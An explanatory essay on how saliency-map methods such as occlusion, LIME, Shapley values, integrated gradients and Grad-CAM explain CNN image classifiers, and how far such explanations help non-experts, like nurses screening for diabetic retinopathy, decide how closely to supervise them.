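# Explaining an image classifier's decisions to the people who must rely on it

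## What must a non-expert understand before relying on an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as healthy or diseased retina, sound or cracked weld, robin or wren. A common design is the convolutional neural network (CNN), which learns the task from labelled example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. Because there are no written rules to look up, researchers have developed many methods for explaining a CNN's decisions. The most familiar methods produce a saliency map, a picture laid over the input that marks the regions that, according to the method, led to the decision. Explanations are supposed to help the people responsible for a classifier's results, who often have no training in machine learning, decide how closely to monitor it.

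A nurse in a Thai primary care clinic screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. She photographs each eye, and a deep-learning system immediately recommends whether to refer the patient. Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists, some 200 of them retina specialists, for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes, so specialist readings are scarce. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients from nine sites that used a system of this kind. As a safety mechanism, regional retina specialists also read every image. Measured against a reference standard set by separate expert adjudication, the system caught 91.4% of the vision-threatening cases and the specialists caught 84.8%. The system correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without vision-threatening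 disease, and the specialists correctly cleared 95.5%.

The check takes specialist time for every patient, and the people checking missed more disease than the system did. It can still help, because a second reader who misses different patients will catch some of the disease the first one missed, though the averages don't show how many patients both missed. Suppose the nurse has to decide whether to continue the check.

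### From pixels to a percentage

A digital colour photograph is three grids of numbers, which give the strength of red, green and blue at every point. The first layer of a CNN holds a set of filters, each a small grid of numbers called weights. The network places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, and adds the products and a constant. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The sums form a feature map, a grid that records where that filter responded and how strongly.

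A three-by-three filter whose rows all read −1, 0, 1 detects one kind of vertical edge, with dark on the left and bright on the right. If we ignore colour and the constant, a patch whose rows all read 10, 10, 200 gives −10 + 0 + 200 = 190 per row, or 570 in total. An evenly lit patch gives 0. If the bright side is on the left, the total is −570, which the next step, a function called ReLU, changes to zero, as it does every negative number. A pooling step then shrinks the map, often by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block.

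Filters in the next layer slide over the whole stack of feature maps from the layer before, so they can respond to arrangements of edges, and later filters to arrangements of those. Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020), in *CNN Explainer*, describe a teaching tool built around a small CNN with ten everyday classes, among them lifeboats, ladybirds and cups of espresso. After the last pooling step in that network, the photograph has become ten feature maps of 13 by 13 numbers, or 1,690 numbers in all. For each class the network multiplies these by a further 1,690 weights and adds up the results. The total is the class score. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

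$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for three classes become about 84%, 11% and 4%.

That 84% is easy to misread because it only shows how the listed classes compare with each other. Users of the teaching tool can upload any picture, such as a wedding photograph, and the ten probabilities will still add up to 100%. The formula also doesn't ensure that answers with a probability of 84% are right 84 times in 100.

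A procedure called backpropagation, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It adjusts them little by little so that the network makes fewer mistakes on the labelled images. Every weight can be inspected afterwards, but this doesn't help the nurse. The teaching network has 16,900 weights in its final step alone (and gets only 70.8% of its validation images right), while networks in practical use have millions. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare reading them to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. A weight of 0.3 between two filters can't be interpreted without knowing what both filters respond to, and finding that out is a research project of its own. To show that one unit in a large CNN responds to car windows above car wheels, Voss and colleagues had to generate an image of the pattern favoured at each position of its filter.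 Many units also respond to several unrelated things. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the same obstacle in a network that handles text.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) frames the difficulty as a trade-off between how understandable an explanation is and how faithful it is, meaning how accurately it reports what the network used. A complete list of the weights would be entirely faithful, but no user could understand it. An explanation simple enough for the nurse to understand leaves something out, and she may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

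### One prediction or the whole model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, distinguishes two kinds of trust. A user may trust a single prediction enough to act on it, or trust the model to behave reasonably once it is in use. The nurse must decide whether to trust a prediction with every patient, but she decides whether to trust the model perhaps once a year. That second decision determines whether the specialists can stop reading every image.

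A good test score is weaker evidence for trusting a model than it seems. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it got 94.0% of the held-out posts right. On web pages about the same two subjects it got 57.3% right, not far above chance. The classifier had relied on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not in the world. The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the researchers removed many such cues by hand and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who chose between the two versions by test score would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. This study used text, but an image classifier can fail in the same way whenever there is a distribution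 shift, meaning that the images it is used on differ from the test images.

A classifier can also make a correct prediction using irrelevant parts of an image. Meske and Bunde (2020), in *Transparency and Trust in Human-AI-Interaction*, trained a CNN to detect malaria parasites in photographs of blood cells. It was right about 96% of the time, yet the LIME maps for some of its correct answers highlighted questionable or irrelevant parts of the cell image. A nurse looking at such a map cannot tell whether the network was right for reasons that may not hold in another laboratory, or whether the map misrepresents the network's reasons and the network may be fine.

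### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Research on automation distinguished trust from reliance well before image classifiers became common. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output. People can trust or rely on a machine too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

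For a classifier, overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments that measured such behaviour in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person who accepts a correct output may have relied on it or may have reached the same answer alone. To tell these cases apart, 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer first, then see the advice, then revise. Overall accuracy can also hide overreliance. Someone who accepts every output from a classifier that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but will have overrelied on every error.

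People's trust in an AI system seems only loosely related to whether they follow its advice. In an experiment on checking written claims, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between the two, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people followed the advice. The paper also reports negative correlations within the separate experimental groups, which are hard to reconcile with the pooled figure, so neither result is strong evidence. Interviews with users of a real image classifier also suggest a loose relationship. For *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues talked to 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. On the whole, the users called the app trustworthy, but they still compared its answers with reference photographs or asked other birders before accepting them, and some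 would not have used it to identify a sick bird for a vet. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to what a user will do with the next output, and it cannot show what they should do.

### What it means to have an intuition for a classifier

People who work with a machine for long enough often feel that they know how it behaves. We can test this for an image classifier by showing them new images. A user has an intuition for the classifier if she can predict which class it will give each image and when that class will be wrong.

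In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call predicting the classifier's output, $f(x)$, forward simulation. How well people do this is usually called simulatability. Doshi-Velez and Kim show the person an explanation along with the image. Colin and colleagues remove the explanation before the test, so people have to apply whatever rule they learned from earlier examples. Their score does not depend on whether they liked the explanations. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives a similarly simple definition for foreseeing failure, a mental model that sorts inputs into those the person trusts the AI to get right and those she does not.

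Predicting a classifier's answers and predicting when it will be wrong are different abilities, and a test of only one can overstate how well a user understands the classifier. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 images out of 100, and the user can see the right answer for herself. If she always guesses that the classifier will give that answer, she predicts its output correctly 95% of the time but foresees none of its five errors. She may also know that the classifier makes mistakes on dark photographs but have no idea which wrong class it will pick.

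People who know the subject can get some of this knowledge from experience. Users of the bird identification app Merlin were warier when it named a species that is rare in the area, or when the bird was one of the small brown ones that human experts also struggle to identify. One suspected that the training images didn't include sick birds and expected the app to do "something crazy" with them. None of this came from an explanation of the network. Several other users knew too little about birds to judge the app this way. One said it had been perfect as far as they could tell, but added, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes."

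Practice alone may not teach a user when a classifier is likely to fail. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate AI agents relative to themselves. They also expect an agent that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against it. What a user does learn can become outdated when the developer replaces the model with a version that fails on different inputs.

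### Three degrees of supervision

There are several ways to check a classifier, and they require different knowledge. In per-case review, a person looks at every output before it takes effect, as the retina specialists did in Thailand. The reviewer needs to judge one prediction at a time, and can in principle do so without any opinion of the model.

In a lighter arrangement, the classifier decides most cases by itself and an abstention rule sends the uncertain ones to a person. The Thai project handled poor photographs in roughly this way. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the system marked some blurred or dark images as ungradable. The protocol at first referred those patients to an ophthalmologist automatically. After visiting the clinics, the team changed it so that eye specialists reviewed the image and medical records before any patient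 had to travel. The weakness of any such rule is that no reviewer sees the images that the classifier gets wrong but doesn't pass on.

When people monitor only a classifier's overall performance, nobody checks individual outputs in time to stop them. Someone audits a sample afterwards or tracks the error rate, and withdraws the classifier if the results get worse. This approach relies almost entirely on trust in the model. Lee and See observe that trust replaces supervision where direct observation is impractical. Mistaken trust therefore does more damage as supervision decreases.

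Most of the evidence about reliance comes from the arrangement with the most human oversight, in which a person makes the final decision on each case. Every definition of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis found keeps the human in control in this way. Experiments with this arrangement can show whether explanations make reviewers better or worse, but whether the classifier could be used safely without reviewers is a separate question.

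### What an explanation would have to achieve

Some systems run without explaining their outputs or having a person check each one. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention systems that sort mail by postal code and systems that help aircraft avoid collisions. They consider explanation unnecessary when errors have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use thoroughly enough to accept its imperfections. People have reason to want an explanation when testing is incomplete, for instance because nobody can list all the situations in which the system might fail.

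If the nurse's clinic wants to supervise the classifier less because explanations are available, four conditions must all be met. The explanations must accurately reflect how the classifier makes its decisions, and the nurse must interpret them correctly. What she learns from them must let her predict the classifier's errors, and those errors must be the ones that matter in use.

Faithfulness, correct reading and foresight can each fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test. Testing faithfulness requires no users. A common method is to blank out the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest and measure how far the class score drops. Testing correct reading requires experiments with people, because even a perfectly faithful map may mark a patch of retina without showing whether the colour, texture or outline made the difference. Experimenters can plant a known cue in the training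 images and see whether users name it. Testing foresight requires new images and a separate count of the failures that people predicted, for the reason given in the 95% example.

Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly sort evaluations into those that use a formal proxy and no people, those that give people a simplified task, and those that have real users do the real task. The open problems they list include which proxies suit which applications and which features of a real task a simplified one must keep. A high score on a proxy therefore can't replace testing with people.

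Only observation where the classifier is used can show whether the foreseen errors are the important ones. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics and found a tension between the image quality the system required and the quality that clinics with limited resources could deliver. Lighting varied between clinics, and some photographs were blurred or dark. A nurse who had formed her intuition on clear, well-lit images would have had no practice with such photographs.

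## How is a map of the important image regions made?

A saliency map starts as a set of numbers, one for each part of the image, and a colour scale turns them into a picture. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to calculate the numbers. Some methods cover parts of the image and run the classifier again. Others calculate how the class score would respond to small changes in the pixels, and others combine feature maps that the network has already computed. All of these methods produce post-hoc explanations, which means they work on a finished network that was not designed to explain its decisions.

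Two methods can give quite different maps of the same decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods put the parts of the input in the same order of importance. The paper argues that every such method depends on assumptions, such as what counts as removing part of an image or which blank input to compare the image with. Because the methods measure different things, their maps can differ without anyone having made a mistake.

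### Covering parts of the image

The simplest way to find out whether a region matters is to cover it and see how the classifier's output changes, a method known as occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether their network recognised objects or only the objects' surroundings by moving a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how the square moves in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, and how the recorded changes form the heatmap.

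One of the photographs showed a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. Zeiler and Fergus also noted the top-ranked class at each position of the square, and it was "tennis ball" when the square hid the face but not the ball. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A strong response to a feature inside the network therefore does not prove that the feature decided the class.

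The size of the square affects the map. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tried six sizes between 10 by 10 and 90 by 90 pixels and found 35 by 35 a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. They also kept regions that raised the class score when covered, which may contain an object of a competing class. The classifier has to run once for each position of the square, so crossing a 224-by-224 photograph in steps of 8 pixels takes 28 × 28 = 784 runs.

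A drop in the score is also hard to interpret. A photograph with a grey square in it is an unnatural image, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that the score may fall simply because the training data contained nothing like it. The score can also stay the same when the square covers something important, if the image contains the same evidence twice. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them is visible and 0.1 if both are covered. A square that hides one dog at a time never lowers the probability, so the map marks neither dog as important.

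### Covering many regions at once

LIME deals with this by covering regions in random combinations. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A list of ones and zeros records which superpixels are visible. LIME draws many such lists at random, greys out the superpixels marked zero, and runs the classifier on each altered image. It then looks for a simple formula that gives each superpixel a weight, so that the weights of the visible ones add up to roughly the probability that the classifier gave. Ribeiro and colleagues write the general goal as

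$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is the image, and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple formulas. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near the image, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. For the linear formulas that LIME uses, the first term is a weighted squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

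Here $z$ is an altered image, $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros, and $D$ is its distance from the original image. Images closer to the original count for more, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly an image's influence falls as $D$ grows. The penalty is infinite for any formula that uses more than $K$ superpixels. Finding the best $K$ superpixels exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a standard statistical technique, and then fits their weights by least squares.

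Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with $K = 10$ on Inception, a large CNN made by Google, using a photograph of a Labrador and an acoustic guitar. The network's top three classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The LIME map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake is understandable. The map showed only superpixels with positive weights and greyed out everything else, so it did not show evidence against the class. Each explanation of an Inception prediction took around ten minutes on the equipment of the time.

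In the photograph with two dogs, LIME does better than the moving square because it gives both dogs credit. If we treat each dog as one superpixel, weight all four combinations of visible and hidden dogs equally and allow a constant, the best-fitting formula is 0.3 plus 0.4 for each visible dog. But this formula predicts 0.7 for one dog, where the classifier gives 0.9, and 1.1 for two, which is impossible for a probability. Adding a separate weight for each dog cannot capture the fact that either dog is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may be too irregular for a faithful explanation of this kind, even in the neighbourhood of a single image. They suggest measuring how badly the explanation fits the altered images and telling the user, which seems sensible.

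The paper that introduced LIME also gives an example of a reason that LIME cannot express. Suppose a model labels a photograph "retro" because it has a sepia tone. The tone belongs to the whole photograph, so no list of present and absent superpixels can represent it. LIME would still produce a map, and a user could not tell from the map that the real reason was missing.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide the proceeds of cooperation, offer another way to share out the credit. They answer the question of how much a region adds to the score, averaged over every order in which someone could uncover the regions. Whichever of the two dogs appears first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other then adds nothing. Each dog comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.4. The two values add up to 0.8, exactly the difference between the original photograph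 and the one with both dogs covered. For $M$ regions, the value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all regions, $S$ is a set of regions already visible and $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only those are visible. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before region $i$.

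The number of combinations doubles with every additional region, so an exact calculation for single pixels is infeasible even for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 of them. A popular approximation, KernelSHAP, samples some of the combinations and fits a weighted linear formula, much as LIME does, but with weights that make the result an estimate of the Shapley values. Users of any Shapley method must also decide how to replace a missing region. Sarpong and Commey describe two common choices. One is a fixed or randomly drawn replacement, and the other is values typical given the rest of the image. The two choices generally give different Shapley values unless the features are statistically independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph rarely are.

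### The gradient of the class score

Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP need only the classifier's outputs, so a hospital could use them on a product whose maker keeps the network secret. Someone with access to the network can get a map much faster with backpropagation. In training, this procedure calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. With the weights held fixed, it can also calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which a class score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

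Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier that just multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In that case the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A CNN is not that simple, but close to a given image $I_0$ its score $S_c$ for class $c$ behaves approximately as if it were:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

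A colour pixel has three gradients, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues ignore the signs and keep the largest, so a pixel with gradients of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets 0.05 on the map. Without the signs, a viewer can see that the score is sensitive to this pixel but not that more green would lower it. The whole map takes a single backward pass through the network.

A gradient map shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed a little, which may not be the pixels that produced the score. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input and the output $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no credit, even though nothing else could have raised the output. The same could happen with the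 nurse's classifier. If a photograph shows so much bleeding in the retina that the score for "refer" has levelled off, small changes to the bleeding would make little difference to the score, and the map might be faint where the bleeding is.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, answers the question of which pixels account for the difference between the score of this image and the score of a blank one. The blank image, called the baseline, is usually black. The method fades the picture in from the baseline, adds up the gradients along the way, and multiplies the result by how far each pixel has moved:

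$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network's output, $x$ is the image and $x'$ is the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the journey from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, the input has moved by 2, and the credit is 1, the full change in the output. The credits of all pixels always add up to the difference between the two scores. In practice the calculation takes between 20 and 300 runs.

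If the baseline is black, a pixel that is already black in the photograph doesn't change, so it gets no credit even if its blackness is what identified the class. The route from the baseline to the image also has to be chosen, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other routes also give credits with the correct total. The total is therefore a check on the arithmetic that many different maps can pass.

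Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. When the first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one throughout and so determines the output. Shapley values split the credit equally, because neither input can raise the output while the other is still at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

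Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and distributes it backwards through the network to the pixels, tracking how much of the score arrived through each connection. Under the simplest rule, a unit that received 3 from one input and 1 from another passes three quarters of its share of the score back to the first and one quarter to the second. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in a technical review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, that a common version of the method is nearly the same as multiplying each pixel by its gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different maps for two networks that produce identical outputs for every possible image. This objection is reasonable for someone who cares only about the classifier's behaviour, but it may not matter to an engineer who wants to trace the calculation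 inside one particular network.

### Maps from the last convolutional layer

Pixel-level gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots, and some versions barely differ between classes. Selvaraju and colleagues used a photograph of a cat and a dog to test guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works backward through the network. The maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" looked almost the same. A user learns little from such a pair about why the network chose one class over the other.

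Class activation mapping (CAM), introduced by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, uses the final feature maps instead. The small teaching network described earlier multiplies every number in its final maps by a separate weight. CAM needs a network that first averages each final map over its whole area and then gives each average one weight per class. For a network like this, and leaving out a constant, we can write the class score in two ways:

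$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \;=\; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\;\sum_k w_k^c\, A^k_{ij}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of cells in the map, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of map $k$ for class $c$. The first version describes what the network does. The second adds up the same products cell by cell, and its inner sum is the CAM map. Each cell of the CAM map is therefore that position's contribution to the score, apart from the common factor $1/Z$.

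CAM maps differ clearly between classes. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. In photographs of people brushing their teeth, the maps highlighted the toothbrush.

The drawback is that many CNNs have additional layers between the final feature maps and the class scores. Zhou and colleagues removed these layers and retrained the networks, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Retraining would also create a problem for a hospital, because the maps would describe the new classifier rather than the one the hospital had tested.

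Grad-CAM avoids the retraining. It takes the network as it is and uses gradients to estimate how much each feature map matters for the class. The weight of feature map $k$ is the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over that map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The saliency map is the positive part of the weighted sum of feature maps:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

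Selvaraju and colleagues prove that, for the kind of network CAM requires, the weights equal CAM's up to a constant factor.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has only two final feature maps, each with four cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The class score is 2 times the mean of $A^1$ minus 4 times the mean of $A^2$. The means are 1 and 0.25, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. We might imagine that the first map responds to signs of disease and the second to signs that the eye is healthy.

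To find the weights, we ask what happens if one cell increases by 1. The mean of its map increases by 0.25. For a cell of $A^1$ the score therefore rises by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and for a cell of $A^2$ it falls by 4 × 0.25 = 1. The gradient is the same in all four cells of a map, so averaging changes nothing and the Grad-CAM weights are 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\,A^1 - 1\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

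These numbers add up to 1, the class score. ReLU then changes the −1 to 0, which removes the evidence against the class, so the user sees a map with a single bright cell at top left.

The loss is easier to appreciate if we change the value at the bottom right of $A^2$ and leave everything else alone:

| Value in $A^2$ | Class score | Weighted sum, top left | Weighted sum, bottom right | Map shown to the user |
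|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 at top left |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 at top left |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 | 2 at top left |

The score falls from 2 to −1, but the map stays the same. A nurse who saw only the maps could not tell whether an image had no evidence against the diagnosis or stronger evidence against it than for it.

Selvaraju and colleagues used ReLU to cut off the negatives because they expected negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture. They tested the maps by drawing a box around the brightest area and comparing it with the true position of the object. The error rate was 59.65% with ReLU and 74.98% without it. This is a good reason to remove the negative cells if the aim is to find the object, but a person who has to decide whether to accept the classifier's answer may well need to see them.

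They also describe how to map the regions that count against the class, by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging them. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, the weighted sum is −2 at top left and 1 at bottom right, and ReLU leaves only the 1. A user with both maps can see where the evidence for and against the class is. But she can't compare its strength if the software scales each map to its own maximum, because the 2 in the original map and the 1 in this one then get the same colour.

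The example also suits Grad-CAM better than most real networks do. The cells added up to the score because the network only averaged and weighted the feature maps to get it. If there are more layers after the feature maps, the gradient may differ from cell to cell, and averaging can hide this. Suppose a feature map raises the score when it responds on the left of the image and lowers it by the same amount when it responds on the right. The gradients average to zero, so Grad-CAM leaves out the feature map even though the decision may depend on it. Tests of faithfulness are needed to find out how often real maps of important regions mislead in this or other ways.

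### From a coarse grid to a coloured picture

A Grad-CAM map has only as many cells as the feature maps it comes from. For VGG, the CNN that Selvaraju and colleagues used most, this is a 14 by 14 grid of numbers. If the input is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between neighbouring cells with intermediate values that the network never computed. If one cell is 0 and the next is 1, the pixels in between get values such as 0.25 and 0.5.

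The result is a smooth glow whose edge is positioned largely by the grid, though it can look like the outline of something. Thin objects may not show up at all. Selvaraju and colleagues report a photograph whose map failed to highlight the bicycles, and they suspect the low resolution. Small signs of disease in a retina are difficult for the same reason. A glow around a spot a few pixels wide also covers a good deal of the surrounding tissue, so the nurse cannot tell whether the spot or the tissue mattered.

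The map is coarse because it is made from the network's final grid. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their filters respond to local details such as edges, and when Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM for those layers, the maps located the object less well. Zhou and colleagues instead made the final grid finer. Their modified version of GoogLeNet, another CNN, had a final grid of 14 by 14 and located objects better than the standard version with 7 by 7, but it classified images less well. To get more detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map. The combined picture shows the stripes on the cat and leaves out the dog, but its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which by itself hardly distinguished the two animals.

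Colours can mislead even more easily than edges. In a shorter paper also titled *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) mention that they normalise the maps for display. With CAM, this means rescaling the values to lie between 0 and 1. The brightest colour then marks the strongest cell in that map, however weak it is. If the 4 in the worked example were 0.04, the top left corner would be just as bright. Red therefore doesn't mean the classifier is confident, and colours can't be compared between two patients' maps.

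A map can be clear even for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, by changes too small to notice, until VGG classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" was about 1 in 10 to the power of 20, yet Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the two animals correctly. The researchers present this as a strength of the method, and it is one for finding objects. But software can draw a map for any class on the list, so a map that highlights the right place does not confirm the diagnosis.

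The colours in these maps have no fixed meaning. In the first figure of the longer Grad-CAM paper, evidence for the class is red in the Grad-CAM maps but blue in the occlusion maps, and a caption explains the difference. A clinic would need a similar explanation on the screen, and should add that an uncoloured area may contain evidence against the class.

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) measured how much display style affects people's judgement. They recruited 90 students and members of an online panel, whom they describe as laypeople who may have little background in AI. Each person saw Grad-CAM maps in one of three styles: a heatmap with continuous colours, contour lines, or a mask that shows or hides each region. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of the same map with different cut-off values and selected those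 that captured the object in the photograph well.

People accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map covered too much and 2.41 when it covered too little. Among the maps that covered too much, they accepted 3.90 versions for heatmaps and 2.63 for masks. They apparently excused the dimmer areas of a heatmap as unimportant, which they could not do with a mask. As the overlap between map and object increased, approval also rose nearly twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. The cut-off values mattered too, most of all the lowest value shown.

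Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose doubtful cases, so the effect is probably smaller for maps that obviously fit or obviously miss. But a developer can still make the same explanation of the same decision look more or less convincing by adjusting the display. The participants were also judging whether the map fitted the object, not whether the network used the object. In a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf, integrated gradients attributed part of the prediction to the leaf. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the surroundings may really have contributed to the prediction. A viewer who rejects such a map as inaccurate could be rejecting one that correctly shows what the network used.

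### Choosing what to give credit to

A method can give credit to single pixels, square cells or superpixels, and recent research treats this choice as important in its own right. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) compares many methods on the same networks, and two of its comparison methods use KernelSHAP and differ only in their regions. One divides the image into about 50 superpixels, and the other splits it by brightness into two parts. The researchers restored each image's pixels in the map's order of importance and tracked the probability of the predicted class, which should rise early if the order is good. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the average probability was 0.736 with superpixels and 0.553 with the two-way split.

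Their own method, MorphoSHAP, assigns credit to shapes. At each brightness level in the image, it finds the connected areas that are darker or brighter than that level. Once it fills the holes in these areas, any two are either separate or nested, so they form a hierarchy of small shapes within larger ones. It gives each shape one of eight size levels, from under 1% of the image to half or more, and one of six labels: elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex. KernelSHAP then replaces omitted shapes with grey to estimate how much each shape adds to the class score.

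Each contribution keeps its sign, so an explanation can show, for example, that a large elongated structure supports the class with +0.41 and that a medium-sized rectangle counts against it. Because the labels mean the same thing in every image, the researchers can also add up contributions over many images to describe what supports a class in general. They report, for instance, that the predictions for spiral galaxies depended on "rectangle" cores and "complex" arms. The vocabulary is still rough, and an astronomer would probably not describe a galaxy that way.

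In the test with restored pixels, MorphoSHAP scored 0.876 on ImageNet and Grad-CAM scored 0.685, averaged over two CNNs and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. MorphoSHAP came first on four of the five image collections in this test and on three of the five in the reverse test, which removes the most important pixels first. It took 0.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.02 for Grad-CAM and 1.64 for integrated gradients. The old objection that methods which cover regions are too slow for everyday use is therefore much weaker.

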